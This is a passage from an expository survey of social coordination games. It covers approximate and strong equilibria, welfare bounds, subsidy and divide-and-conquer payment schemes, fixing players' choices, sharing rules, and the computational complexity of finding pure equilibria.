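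| Player 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

A player on an option she values at 0 gets at most 4, while her favourite would give her at least 6, so she would switch. That leaves eight outcomes, of which three are pure equilibria. In one, players 1 and 2 are on A and player 3 is on C, with utilities of 8, 7 and 6. Players 2 and 3 can move to B together, where they get 8 and 7. This leaves player 1 alone with 6, so she and player 3 move to C and get 7 and 8. Player 2 is then alone, so she and player 1 move back to A, which restores the first equilibrium.

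In each of these moves, one of the two players improves only from 7 to 8, so all three equilibria are 1.14-approximate strong equilibria. With own values of 100, 77 and 0 and a match worth 42, some player or pair can always gain by a larger factor, 1.19. If partners may share unequally, the ring of three rules out any factor below √2, because a strong equilibrium must also be stable against moves by single players.

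### A factor of 2 from the one-shot procedure

The one-shot procedure, which starts everyone on one option and lets each player leave it once, also gives some stability against groups that move together. Anshelevich and Sekar prove that with threshold α it ends in a (1+α)-approximate strong equilibrium. The best threshold for groups is therefore α = 1, where players leave for any gain and the approximation factor is 2.

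To see why, suppose first that a group that might move at the end includes players who left the starting option during the procedure, and take the one who left earliest. When she left, everyone else in the group was still on the starting option. So whichever option she moves to now, the players she finds there were either already on it or on the starting option with her when she left. She can therefore gain at most a factor of 1 + 1/α, just as if she moved alone.

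Otherwise, nobody in the group has ever left the starting option. A member who moves to option k gets what k offers her now, which is at most α times her current utility, plus her gains from the members who move there with her. She already gets those gains at the starting option, so they add at most her current utility. Her new utility is therefore at most (1 + α) times her current utility.

This second case can come very close to the bound. Suppose two players are together on the starting option, where each gains 1 from the match, and each values another option at 0.99. Neither gains by moving alone, but if they move together, each gets 1.99.

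A planner has to choose which kind of stability matters more. A threshold of 1.618 gives the best factor for single players, but the factor for groups is then 2.618. A threshold of 1 makes both factors 2, which is better for groups but worse for single players. Under equal sharing, the procedure's two welfare bounds still guarantee at least a third of the optimal welfare at this threshold, however many options there are.

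### Why group moves end when everyone more than doubles

Rahn and Schäfer give a different argument for the factor of 2. It requires partners to receive equal payoffs, but it allows players' options to be restricted, and it shows that players can reach a stable outcome by themselves.

Take a group K that is about to move. Let Q be the sum of its members' own values, I the sum of their gains from each other, and E the sum of their gains from outsiders. Their total utility is Q + I + E. Because partners get equal payoffs, the outsiders also get E from the group, so the part of welfare that the move can affect is Q + I + 2E. Write Q′, I′ and E′ for the same sums after the move. If every member more than doubles her utility, then

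$$Q'+I'+E' \;>\; 2(Q+I+E).$$

The change in welfare is therefore

$$(Q'+I'+2E')-(Q+I+2E)\;>\;Q+I+E'\;\ge\;0.$$

The group gains more than the outsiders lose, so every such move raises welfare. There are finitely many outcomes, so the moves must eventually stop at a 2-approximate strong equilibrium.

The optimum is therefore a 2-approximate strong equilibrium, because no deviation can increase welfare. If players ignore improvements of up to a factor of 2, a planner with equal sharing can keep the optimum stable against groups as well as individuals. With an imbalance of γ, the same calculation gives a factor of 1 + γ, because outsiders lose at most γE.

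For any factor below 2, group moves can go on forever. Rahn and Schäfer let each player "support" one player, possibly herself. Two players gain from each other only if both support the same member of the pair, and the size of the gain depends on their positions around a circle. With four players, the first starts by supporting herself and the others all support the fourth, giving utilities of 0, 2, 4 and 6. The first three players then jointly switch their support to the third and get 2, 4 and 6, while the fourth drops to 0. This is the starting situation with the roles shifted by one place. The third player improves by a factor of only 1.5 and the other two by at least 2. With five players the smallest factor is 1.75, and with ten it is 1.99. Welfare stays the same after every move because the group gains exactly as much as the abandoned player loses.

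### The two meanings of 1.618

Rahn and Schäfer also show that a stable outcome can be missing for every factor below 1.618, which cycling alone does not prove. Their network has a single cycle, a triangle of three players. Player 1 may choose A or C, player 2 may choose B or A, and player 3 may choose C or B. Each player gets 1 for choosing the first option listed and 0 for the other. Two players who choose the same option each get 1.618 from the match.

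Any two players have only one option in common, so at most one pair can match. If players 1 and 2 are on A and player 3 is on C, their utilities are 2.618, 1.618 and 1. Players 2 and 3 can move to B and get 2.618 and 1.618, so both improve by a factor of 1.618. In every other kind of outcome, some player can improve by at least this factor by moving alone. If a match is worth g, one member of the moving pair improves by a factor of g and the other by a factor of (1+g)/g. The value 1.618 comes from setting these equal, which gives g² = g + 1.

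The one-shot procedure also produced 1.618, but as an upper bound, a factor that always suffices against single players when every option is open. In the triangle it is a lower bound, because groups can always upset the outcome at any smaller factor. The outcome just described is an exact pure equilibrium, so no single player gains by deviating from it. If every option were open, all three players could choose A and get 4.24, 3.24 and 3.24, and no group would want to deviate.

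| Who may move | Options | Sharing | Smallest factor that always suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single players | Four or more, all open | Any | Between 1.414 and 1.618 |
| Single players | Restricted | Equal | 1 |
| Groups | Two, both open | Any | 1 |
| Groups | Three or more, all open | Any | Between 1.414 and 2 |
| Groups | Three or more, restricted | Equal | Between 1.618 and 2 |

On a network without cycles, an exact strong equilibrium exists under equal sharing even if options are restricted. Rahn and Schäfer find it by imagining the players choosing in sequence, from the root of the tree outwards, each foreseeing how those after her will respond. The resulting choices are a strong equilibrium of the original game, in which everybody chooses at once.

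This relies on two assumptions: a match is worth the same whichever option it is on, and players gain nothing from each other when their options differ. In a two-player game without these features, the first player to move may cooperate only because the second would otherwise retaliate. If both choose at once, the second can't respond to the first player's choice, so the first prefers to defect.

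### How much welfare group stability guarantees

Stability against groups also limits how bad an equilibrium can be. Let s be an α-approximate k-equilibrium, s\* the optimum, and K any group of k players. If everyone in K switches to their option in s\*, at least one member i ends up with at most α times her utility in s. After the switch she would have her own value from s\* and all her gains in s\* from coordinating with the rest of K, so these add up to at most $\alpha u_i(s)$.

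Rahn and Schäfer then remove her from the group and repeat the argument with the remaining k − 1 players until nobody is left. They add up the resulting inequalities. Each player's own value appears once in the sum. Each match within K also appears only once, for whichever partner left the group first, although both partners benefit from it. With equal sharing, the sum therefore includes half of the joint gain from each match.

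The next step is to average over all groups of size k. A given player is in a fraction k/n of them, and if she is in the group, a given partner is in it too with probability (k−1)/(n−1). Writing A(s\*) for the sum of own values in the optimum and P(s\*) for the sum of joint gains, this gives

$$A(s^*)+\frac{k-1}{2(n-1)}\,P(s^*)\;\le\;\alpha\,u(s).$$

The left side is at least (k−1)/(2(n−1)) times the optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most

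$$\frac{2\alpha\,(n-1)}{k-1}.$$

For 100 players, the bound takes these values:

| Largest group k | Bound for α = 1 | Worst known example for α = 1 | Bound for α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 198 | 197 | 396 |
| 10 | 22 | 21 | 44 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The example for k = 10 has ten central players and 90 outer players. Two players who choose the same option gain 1 each, unless both are outer players. Everyone can choose a common option. The central players also share a second option, and the outer players share a third. If everyone avoids the common option, the central players get 9 each and the outer players get nothing, for a welfare of 90. Outer players would gain nothing by moving to the common option without a central player, and a central player who moved there in a group of ten would have at most nine partners, no more than she has now. If all 100 players moved, welfare would be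 1,890.

So stability against pairs guarantees little in a large population. With 100 players and restricted options, it limits to 198 a ratio that would otherwise be unbounded. When every option is open and partners share equally, single-player stability already guarantees a ratio of at most 100 for 100 players, so the bound of 198 adds nothing.

Stability against all groups gives a much better welfare guarantee. Anshelevich and Sekar also prove that under equal sharing, every exact strong equilibrium has at least half of the optimal welfare. The guarantee cannot be better than half when players' options are restricted. Suppose two players match with each other and get 1 each. Each has another possible partner, who can match only with that player and now gets nothing. Each player would also get 1 from switching to that partner, so neither has a reason to switch, although welfare would rise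 from 2 to 4 if both switched.

Equal sharing is essential here. In the example where the price of stability approaches m, no group can recover the lost welfare, because the partners who left would have to give up utility to return. All the equilibria in that example are strong, even though with three options they lose almost two thirds of the optimal welfare.

### Checking and finding group-stable outcomes

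Rahn and Schäfer study the complexity of these outcomes in games where partners share equally and options may be restricted. Although there are exponentially many groups, an algorithm can check efficiently whether any of them can profitably move from a given outcome. If some group can, then so can a connected group whose members all move to the same option. For each option, the algorithm therefore starts with all the players who could move there and removes anyone who would not gain enough if all the rest moved. This may make the move less attractive to others, who are then removed in turn. Any players left at the end form a group that can profitably move. If none are left for any option, the outcome is stable.

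Limiting the size of the group can make checking harder. For a fixed limit, such as three, an algorithm can try every group. But if the limit k is part of the input and may be large, checking is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The procedure above finds the largest group that would gain, which may have more than k members. Finding a smaller one inside it can be as hard as finding k people in a network who all know each other.

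Deciding whether an exact solution exists is also hard. The problem is NP-complete for k-equilibria, for every fixed k of at least 2, and for strong equilibria. To prove this, Rahn and Schäfer build games containing many small sub-games that are unstable by themselves. Each becomes stable only if one of its members can match an outside player. The outside players can also match each other, and deciding whether enough of them stay free is a known hard problem about pairing points in a network.

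Approximate solutions are easier to find. When every option is open, the one-shot procedure achieves a factor of 2 in at most n moves. With equal sharing, one can instead start from the computable outcome with at least 85% of the optimal welfare, then repeatedly use the checking method to find a group whose members can more than double their utilities and let them move. Each move raises welfare, so the final outcome still has at least 85% of the optimal welfare, but the number of moves may be very large.

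### When no outcome resists every group

In games more general than coordination games, there is often no outcome that is stable against groups. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives an example in which three players divide five coins by voting for a ranking. If two of them agree, the player they rank first gets 3 coins, the second gets 2 and the last gets nothing. Whatever the current arrangement, the two players who expect the fewest coins can both gain by agreeing on a ranking that gives them 3 and 2. This remains true if a mediator coordinates the players' choices at random.

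Liu and colleagues therefore look for the arrangement that groups have the least incentive to leave. A mediator randomly draws a combination of options, using probabilities that everybody knows, and tells each player which option to choose. Before the draw, a group may decide to ignore the mediator and play a fixed combination of its own. Its incentive to do so is the average of its members' expected gains, and the algorithm minimises the largest incentive of any group. A solution always exists because it only has to be the best available arrangement.

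In every pure equilibrium of the three-player game with own values of 6, 5 and 0, some pair can gain an average of 1 each by deviating together. If the mediator instead picks A, B or C with equal probability and sends all three players there, each expects 7.67. Players 1 and 2 can then commit to A whatever the draw and expect 16.33 together instead of 15.33, an average gain of 0.5. No group can gain a higher average, and no other arrangement brings the largest average gain below 0.5. This arrangement also has the optimal welfare of 23, compared with 21 in the pure equilibria.

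The averaging matters in this example because all of the pair's gain goes to player 1, so player 2 has no reason to join unless player 1 compensates her. Unlike Rahn and Schäfer, Liu and colleagues assume that group members can share their gains. They also measure incentives as differences, so their numbers are not stability factors.

One could instead measure a group's incentive by the smallest gain among its members, which is closer to the idea of a strong equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this incentive is NP-hard, even approximately and even in games small enough to list every outcome.

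The paper's method can trade a little individual stability for a lot of welfare. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 1 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, with a welfare of 0.4. The mediator's best arrangement is to pick one player at random to defect while the other cooperates, which gives a welfare of 1. Either player could gain 0.1 by always defecting, and the pair could gain an average of 0.1 each by always cooperating.

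Liu and colleagues also compute the highest welfare achievable when single players are willing to pass up gains of up to ε. They prove that this maximum is concave in ε, so each increase in ε adds no more welfare than an equal increase before it. This is the same trade-off as the one between the stability factor and welfare in social coordination games, but with a mediator and with gains measured as differences instead of ratios.

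Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard in general, even if only single players can deviate. The algorithm is fast when the network of influences between players is close to a tree, but its running time also grows in proportion to the number of groups it considers. Thirty players can form more than a billion groups. Liu and colleagues considered only single players and pairs in their experiments on larger networks.

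They also argued that no algorithm could substantially improve on theirs for networks far from a tree, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve logic problems. That hypothesis and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted in October 2026, as Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. A much faster algorithm may therefore exist, although the NP-hardness result still stands. The refutation does not provide a usable one. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new method for logic problems is just an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

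## Payments, switching costs and fixed choices

In a 1.618-approximate equilibrium, a player may be able to raise her utility by 60% by choosing another option, and nothing in the model stops her from doing so. Anshelevich and Sekar suggest that players may stay because of switching costs, some inertia, or a planner who supplements their utilities.

### Why a player might pass up a 60% gain

A player with utility u who could get 1.6u elsewhere will stay if switching costs her at least 0.6u. The cost therefore has to be proportional to her current utility. This is an odd assumption for technical standards, since the cost of new equipment and retraining doesn't depend on how well a firm's present standard serves it. If every switch costs the same amount c, an outcome is stable when nobody can gain more than c by switching. This is the additive definition of approximate equilibrium, and the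 stability factor doesn't describe such outcomes.

Whether a switching cost deters a player also depends on how long she expects to use the new option. If she gets 1 a year and could get 1.6 a year after paying a one-off cost of 3, she recovers the cost in five years, so it deters her only if she expects to use the new option for less time than that. Switching costs also keep players in bad outcomes, so the planner has to get them to a good outcome before the costs take effect.

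People might ignore improvements below a certain percentage of their current utility. If so, an unconditional gift to every player may keep them in place, because the same gain from switching becomes a smaller percentage of their utility. The gift has no effect if people respond to the absolute gain instead. Nothing in the model favors either assumption.

A planner can use a subsidy instead of relying on switching costs or inertia. Paying each player α − 1 times her current utility, on condition that she stays, turns an α-approximate equilibrium into an exact one. The condition is essential because a subsidy that raised the value of all her options by the same percentage would not change her choice. At α = 1.618, the subsidy costs 62% of the outcome's welfare. For the ring of three with everyone on option 1, it totals 3.35, although only player 2 wants to leave and she would gain just 0.414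 by doing so.

### Paying only the players who would leave

Anshelevich and Sekar therefore also consider payments that differ between players. To make an outcome an exact equilibrium, the planner pays each player the most she could gain by switching alone, and pays nothing to players who don't want to switch. For the two firms that agree on standard A, this means paying 0.5 to Firm 2. Firm 1 could make this payment, because it gets 4.5 from agreement instead of the 3 it gets when the firms use different standards.

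How large can the total be? Let s\* be the optimum, X the set of players who would leave it, and $k_i$ the option that player i in X would switch to. Write $g_i$ for her matching gains from the players already there, and G for the sum of these gains over X. Her utility in the optimum is at least her own value for her option there, so

$$\text{total payment}\;\le\;\sum_{i\in X}\big(w_i^{k_i}-w_i^{s_i^*}\big)+G.$$

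The gains in G come from pairs that don't match in the optimum. They therefore add up to at most $P_T-P(s^*)$, where $P_T$ is again the total of all joint gains and P(s\*) is the part that the players collect in the optimum. If everyone chose the same option, welfare would be at least $P_T$. The optimum is at least as good as that, so $A(s^*)+P(s^*)\ge P_T$, and G is at most A(s\*), the total of the own values in the optimum. Replacing G by A(s\*) gives

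$$\text{total payment}\;\le\;\sum_{j\notin X}w_j^{s_j^*}+\sum_{i\in X}w_i^{k_i}\;\le\;A_T,$$

because each player now appears once, with her own value for a single option, and $A_T$ counts everybody's favourite.

The last step uses the one-shot procedure, whose better run has welfare of at least $(\alpha-1)A_T$. If that welfare is a share ρ of the optimum, $A_T$ and the total payment are both at most ρ/(α−1) times the optimal welfare.

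Anshelevich and Sekar interpret this to mean that either the procedure does well and gives the planner a good approximate equilibrium, or it does badly and small payments can support the optimum. With ρ = 0.1 and α = 1.618, payments of at most 16% of the optimal welfare are enough.

The trade-off is less favorable in the middle of the range. With ρ = 0.4, the planner can choose between an outcome with 40% of the optimal welfare and an optimum that may need payments of up to 65% of its welfare. Once ρ reaches 0.618, the bound is at least 100% and is uninformative, because the payments never exceed $A_T$, which never exceeds the optimal welfare. Under equal sharing, the procedure always reaches at least 35% of the optimum at this α, so the bound is never below 57%. The bound guarantees small payments only when gains are unequal and there are many options.

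### How far the bound is from the true cost

The true cost is often much lower than $A_T$. In the ring, a payment of 0.414 to player 2 makes the optimum an equilibrium, and paying even slightly more makes it the only pure equilibrium. The 0.414 is 7.7% of the optimum's welfare of 5.414, while $A_T$ is 3√2, or 78%. Most of the difference comes from replacing G by A(s\*). Nobody player 2 could match has chosen her favourite, so G is 0, but A(s\*) is 2.414. The proof also leaves out the 1 that player 2 already gets from matching player 3.

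The table compares the true cost with the bounds in this game and three others. The "one main beneficiary" game is the three-option example in which every equilibrium loses almost two thirds of the optimal welfare. In the "eleven players" game, ten players each have a different favourite among ten options. Each gains 1 from choosing their favourite and values nothing else. The eleventh player has no favourite but gains 1.1 from each player who matches her, while that player gains nothing from the match.

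| Game | Optimal welfare | Payment needed | Share of optimum | Bound from $A_T$ | Bound from ρ at α = 1.618 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 7 | 0.5 | 7% | 86% | 162% |
| Ring of three | 5.41 | 0.41 | 7.7% | 78% | 162% |
| One main beneficiary | 3.02 | 0.02 | 0.7% | 34% | 56% |
| Eleven players | 12 | 9 | 75% | 83% | 150% |

A planner who knows the game does not need the bounds, because the exact cost of supporting any outcome is the sum of each player's largest gain from switching.

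The example with eleven players shows that payments are not always small. All eleven have to choose the same option in the optimum, and nine of them would each need a payment of 1 to give up their favourites. This total of 9 is the largest possible for ten options and an $A_T$ of 10. The outcome in which everyone chooses the option with the highest total own value has a welfare of at least $A_T/m+P_T$, and using this in the proof in place of $P_T$ lowers the bound on total payments from $A_T$ to $(1-1/m)A_T$, which is 9 in this case.

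Here the planner would spend 9 to raise welfare from 11.1, the level reached without payments, to 12. This is still an improvement if payments only move money around. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024), which studies games where people share the cost of the options they use, adds the subsidy to the social cost because the money might come from taxes on the same people. By that standard, the planner should not pay the eleven players, but the 0.02 in the game with one main beneficiary is well worth spending.

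The subsidy a planner needs can also depend on what the players know. In an example from the same paper, two commuters can share public transport that costs 5. The first could instead travel privately for 4. The second has a bike and a car, and knows that one costs 2 to use and the other 6, but not which is cheaper. Either has an expected cost of 4, so she prefers to pay 2.5 for half of the public transport. Once she learns which is cheaper, she switches to it. The first commuter then travels privately, and the total cost rises from 5 to 6. The planner would now need a subsidy of 0.5 to keep the second commuter on public transport, where none was needed before.

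Because the optimum is hard to compute, Anshelevich and Sekar also give a version of the theorem for an outcome a planner can compute. The planner takes a computable outcome with at least 85% of the optimal welfare and compares it with the outcome where everyone is on the option with the highest total own value. Whichever has the higher welfare needs payments of at most ρ/(α−1) times the optimal welfare, as before. The comparison is necessary because the proof uses only the fact that the optimum's welfare is at least $P_T$, and the 85% outcome alone might fall short of that.

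### Making the good outcome the only equilibrium

These payments keep players at a good outcome but don't necessarily bring them there. The ten firms choosing a location need no payment to stay together, but they may remain scattered if they start that way. No later paper seems to have improved on the payment theorem, but economists have studied the harder problem of paying players so that the good outcome is the only equilibrium.

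Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, consider players who can join a project or stay out. Each participant gains from every other, by an amount that depends on who the two are. Suppose two firms each give up 3 by joining, and each gains 1.5 if the other joins too. Paying both firms 1.5 makes joining together an equilibrium, but staying out together is one as well. To rule out the equilibrium where both stay out, the planner pays one firm the full 3, so that it joins whatever the other does. The other firm can then count on a partner and needs only 1.5, which brings the total payment to 4.5 instead of 3.

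With more players, this scheme, called divide and conquer, ranks the players and pays each one enough to join if everyone ranked before her joins and everyone after her stays out. Of any two players, the one who gains more from the other's joining should come later, because the planner can then deduct that larger gain from her payment. If a ranking can satisfy this for every pair, making everyone joining the only equilibrium costs more than making it one equilibrium among possibly several, and the difference is the sum of the smaller gains of all pairs.

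Unequal gains therefore make uniqueness cheaper. If the two firms split their joint gain of 3 into 2 and 1, the planner pays 3 to the firm that gains 1, and 1 to the other, for a total of 4. If one firm gets the whole gain, the total is 3, and uniqueness costs nothing extra. Bernstein and Winter give the example of shopping malls, where small shops gain a lot from a famous department store and give it little in return. These anchor stores occupy over 58% of the leasable space on average but pay only 10% of the rent.

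With many options, making an outcome the only equilibrium can cost much more, because the players may gather somewhere else. Suppose a planner wants all ten firms in the first firm's favourite place. If the other nine might be together elsewhere, even the first firm needs a payment of 8 to stay. The next four firms in the ranking need 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the rest need almost nothing. The total of 28 is 31% of the optimal welfare, even though the outcome is already an equilibrium without payments. But if the planner knows that the firms are scattered, a tiny payment to one firm is enough, because once it joins the first firm, every other firm gains by following.

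A ranking that is right for every pair may not exist. In the ring of three, each player gains only from the next, so any ranking gets at least one pair wrong. If partners split their gains according to fixed weights, listing the players from the lowest weight to the highest gives a ranking that is right for every pair.

Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds the same ranking in a much larger class of games, whose potential functions have the same weighted form as in social coordination games with fixed weights. Players in these games may have their own values and more than two options. Divide-and-conquer payments are usually a precaution against the worst equilibrium, but Chan proves that they are also the best choice for a less pessimistic planner, as long as she expects an outcome no better for her than the one with the highest potential. A player's position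 in the network does not affect the ranking, because a player with many partners gives a lot to others but also gets a lot from them, and these effects cancel out.

Divide and conquer treats identical players differently, which may be hard to defend in practice. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, obtains equal payments for identical players by assuming that each player sees only a slightly inaccurate private signal of the project's value, and that the planner must commit to the subsidies without knowing that value. Suppose joining costs each of two players 3 and brings each 4 if both join. Under divide and conquer, one player gets 3 and the other nothing. Heijmans's formula gives each player her cost minus half her benefit, which is 1, so the total falls from 3 to 2.

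Neither player would join for a payment of 1 if she were sure the other would stay out, but with private signals she can't be sure. A player with a very good signal joins whatever the other does, so a player with a slightly worse signal knows that the other may well join, and the same reasoning extends to less favourable signals. The player on the borderline acts as if the other had a 50% chance of joining, so the subsidy only has to make joining worthwhile at those odds. With N players, she acts as if every number of other participants from 0 to N − 1 were equally likely. The result depends on everybody knowing about all the subsidies, since each player relies on their effect on the others. It covers only two actions per player, so it does not address players gathering at a third option.

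### Fixing some players' choices

A planner may be able to dictate the choices of a few players, such as public agencies that must follow a government standard. Rahn and Schäfer prove that, under equal sharing, fixing k of the n players at their choices in a target outcome guarantees at least k/n of that outcome's welfare in any equilibrium the other players reach.

The planner fixes the k players with the highest utilities in the target outcome t. Call this group K, and let s be an equilibrium of the remaining players. Any free player could switch to her option in t, where she would get her own value and her gains from the fixed players who match her in t. She must already have at least that much in s. The fixed players are on their options in t already, so the same is true of them. Adding up over all players v gives

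$$u(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{v}w_v^{t_v}+\sum_{j\in K}\;\sum_{v:\,t_v=t_j}\gamma_{vj}\,w(v,j).$$

The double sum contains what the fixed players give to others in t. With equal sharing, this is also what they receive in t, so the right side is at least the total utility of the fixed players in t. They are the k players with the highest utilities, so together they have at least k/n of the target's welfare.

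With unequal sharing, the planner should rank players by their own value in t plus the gains they bring to others, rather than by what they receive. These contributions also add up to the target's welfare, so the same inequality again guarantees a share k/n.

The share can't be larger in general. Rahn and Schäfer show this with a group in which everyone gains equally from matching everyone else, on either of two options. If the planner fixes five of eleven players on one option, the other six can settle on the other. Each of the six matches five players and would still match five if she switched. With a gain of 1 from each match, welfare is 50 instead of 110, a share of exactly 5/11.

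In other games, fixing one more player can make a large difference. If the planner fixes only one of the ten firms, in that firm's favourite place, the others can stay scattered, and total welfare is 10, barely above the guaranteed 9.1. If she fixes a second firm there, a scattered firm would get 2 by joining them, rather than 1 by staying put, so scattering is no longer an equilibrium. In the worst remaining equilibrium, the other eight firms are together somewhere else, and total welfare is 59, well above the guaranteed 18.2.

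Rahn and Schäfer suggest that the planner can release the fixed players once the others have settled, because welfare can only rise after that. This is true when players have no own values, because the potential function is then half of welfare, but it fails when they do. For example, if the planner fixes Firm 2 on standard A, Firm 1 also chooses A and welfare is 7. When she releases Firm 2, it goes back to B and welfare drops to 6. Since the potential can still only rise, releasing the players reduces welfare by at most half, so a share of k/(2n) is still guaranteed.

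Rahn and Schäfer prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of players whose choices must be fixed to guarantee a given welfare. Their proof places an extra player in the middle of every link of a network. This middle player gains only by matching a player at one end of the link, but the end players may settle on private options instead. To guarantee every middle player a match, the planner in effect needs a set of end players that includes at least one from every link, and finding the smallest such set is a well-known hard problem.

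Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, study a related problem for games with two actions, where one player taking the high action makes it more attractive to the others. They look for the smallest group that a planner must force to take the high action so that everyone else's best responses lead to the highest equilibrium. This problem is also NP-complete. They propose an iterative algorithm and compare it in simulations with simple rules that target the most central players.

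### Changing how partners share

A planner who can't pay players may still be able to change how the players divide their gains. Anshelevich and Sekar recommend nearly equal splits, while Rahn and Schäfer find that no sharing rule improves the price of anarchy in general. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different equilibria.

The split matters only to players who match, or who could match by moving alone. When restricted options leave everyone stuck on a private option, no one is in either position, so no split helps. In the optimum, players match, and the split affects who wants to leave. With equal sharing, a player who leaves loses as much from each broken match as her partner does, so a large loss to her partners is also a large loss to her. Equal sharing therefore lowers the price of stability from as much as m to at most 2 − 1/m.

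In the game with one main beneficiary, player 1 gets 1 from each match and her partner gets 0.01. If they split the joint gain of 1.01 equally, each partner gets 0.505 and no longer wants to leave for a favourite worth 0.02. The optimum then becomes an exact equilibrium without outside payments.

An unequal split sometimes works better. With equal splits of 0.55, the eleven players would still not stay together, because nine of them could get 1 from their favourites. If the eleventh player instead gives each of these nine partners 1 out of the joint gain of 1.1, nobody gains by leaving. She keeps 0.1 from each of them and 1.1 from the player whose favourite they all share. Her total is 2, compared with 1.1 when the others scatter. The planner saves the 9 she would otherwise have to pay. But to design such a split, the planner has to know the players' own values and decide in advance which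 outcome she wants.

Unequal splits can also eliminate a bad equilibrium if every option is open. In the example with three couples on three options, each player gets 1 from her partner and would get 0.5 from each member of another couple. Suppose the members of one couple receive the whole joint gain of 1 from each match outside the couple. Either of them could then get 2 by joining another couple, so keeping the three couples apart is no longer an equilibrium. Having all six players on one option still is.

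Anshelevich and Sekar also propose creating gains for pairs of players who are indifferent to matching. Their result covers games without own values, where each pair either gains from matching, is indifferent, or is in conflict and can never share an option. Partners split their gains by weight. If a planner can give indifferent pairs a fraction ω of the usual gain, with ω at least 1/2, a 1/ω-approximate strong equilibrium exists. At ω = 0.8, no group can deviate from this equilibrium and raise every member's utility by more than 25%.

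To find such an outcome, the planner gives each player a weight for how much others gain from her, and adds up the weights on each option. The planner chooses the outcome whose heaviest option is as heavy as possible, then the second heaviest, and so on. When a group moves, some member leaves the heaviest of the options they abandon. Her new option cannot be heavier after the move than her old one was before it, or the planner would have chosen the new outcome instead. She already had at least a fraction ω of the full gain from everyone on her old option, so she can improve by a factor of at most 1/ω. The conflicts make the result interesting, because without them everyone could simply choose the same option.

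## Complexity results for pure equilibria

A planner who knows every own value and joint gain in a game might want a computer to decide whether the game has a pure equilibrium, find one, find the one with the highest welfare, or find an outcome that is at least approximately stable. These tasks differ a lot in difficulty. When players have only two options, an algorithm can find an equilibrium almost as quickly as it can read the game's description, but no efficient algorithm can find the one with the highest welfare unless P = NP.

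An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Trying every outcome is not efficient, since 30 players with three options each can produce about 200 trillion outcomes.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Checking whether a given outcome is an equilibrium is easy, because one only has to compare each player's options. Problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check form the class NP. The hardest of them are called NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for one would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

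Apt and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete when gains can run one way and options are restricted, even if all gains are 1 and nobody has own values. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a game. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions such as "x is true" or "y is false". The question is whether some choice of truth values meets at least one condition in every clause.

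In the game, each variable becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false" and gains nothing from either choice. Each clause becomes a ring of three players, one per condition, that has no equilibrium by itself. Each ring player can also choose the truth value that would meet her condition. This gives her 4, more than any other option can, if the variable's player has chosen the same value, and nothing otherwise.

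When at least one condition in a clause holds, the corresponding player takes her extra option and stays there. This breaks the ring, so the other two players can settle. When none holds, all three stay in the ring and one of them always wants to switch. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. To remove the gain of 4, Apt and colleagues replace the link that provides it with four intermediate players, who copy the variable's player and are each worth 1 to the ring player.

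Large own values can replace the restrictions on options without changing the exact equilibria, so deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is also NP-complete in the social coordination game. A pure equilibrium always exists if partners share equally or in proportion to fixed weights. A 1.618-approximate pure equilibrium exists however they share.

When players' options are restricted, deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is no easier than deciding whether an exact one does. The reduction from 3-SAT can build its clauses from the restricted ring in which matching is worth 99 and some player can always improve her utility tenfold, with the extra option worth more than 100 when its condition holds. The game then has an exact equilibrium if the formula has a solution, and otherwise does not have even a 9-approximate equilibrium. An efficient test for 9-approximate equilibria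 would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, and larger gains give the same result for any other factor.

The hard games have complicated networks. If the network is close enough to a tree, an efficient algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists and find one if it does, whatever the payoffs (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, cited in Ishizuka and Kamiyama, 2022, *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games*). Apt and colleagues conjecture that an equilibrium always exists if each player gains from at most two others, all gains are 1 and there are no own values. Extensive computer simulations seem to support this.

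### Finding an equilibrium that must exist

With equal sharing, players who keep making beneficial switches must eventually reach an equilibrium, because each switch raises the potential function. How long this takes depends on the size of the own values and joint gains. If these are all whole numbers, each beneficial switch raises the potential by at least 1/2. For 100 players whose own values and joint gains are at most 10, the potential never exceeds 25,750, so there can be at most 51,500 switches. If the values and gains have 30 digits, the same calculation gives a limit higher than the number of switches any computer could carry out, although the description of the game is only a few times longer.

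The class PLS (polynomial local search) contains problems in which each candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbouring candidates, and one can efficiently find a neighbour with a better score or confirm that there is none. The aim is to find a candidate that no neighbour improves on. One always exists, so the question is how long it takes to find. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PLS-complete problem.

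A problem can be easy to solve even when local search takes many steps. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) constructs a problem that can be read as a game among players on a line, each with five options, where neighbours receive a common payoff that depends on both their choices. From one starting outcome, only one beneficial switch is available at each step, and 41 players need 8,388,601 switches to reach an equilibrium. But a line is a simple tree, so a different algorithm can find an equilibrium quickly.

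The table shows what is known about games in which partners share equally. Options are "equally distant" if the penalty for a mismatch is the same for any two options, as in the social coordination game.

| Options | What pays | Finding a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Matching | Easy |
| Two | Matching or differing | PLS-complete |
| Three or more, equally distant | Matching, with small whole-number values | Easy |
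| Three or more, equally distant | Matching, with any values | Open |
| Positions on a tree or a grid | Being close | Easy |
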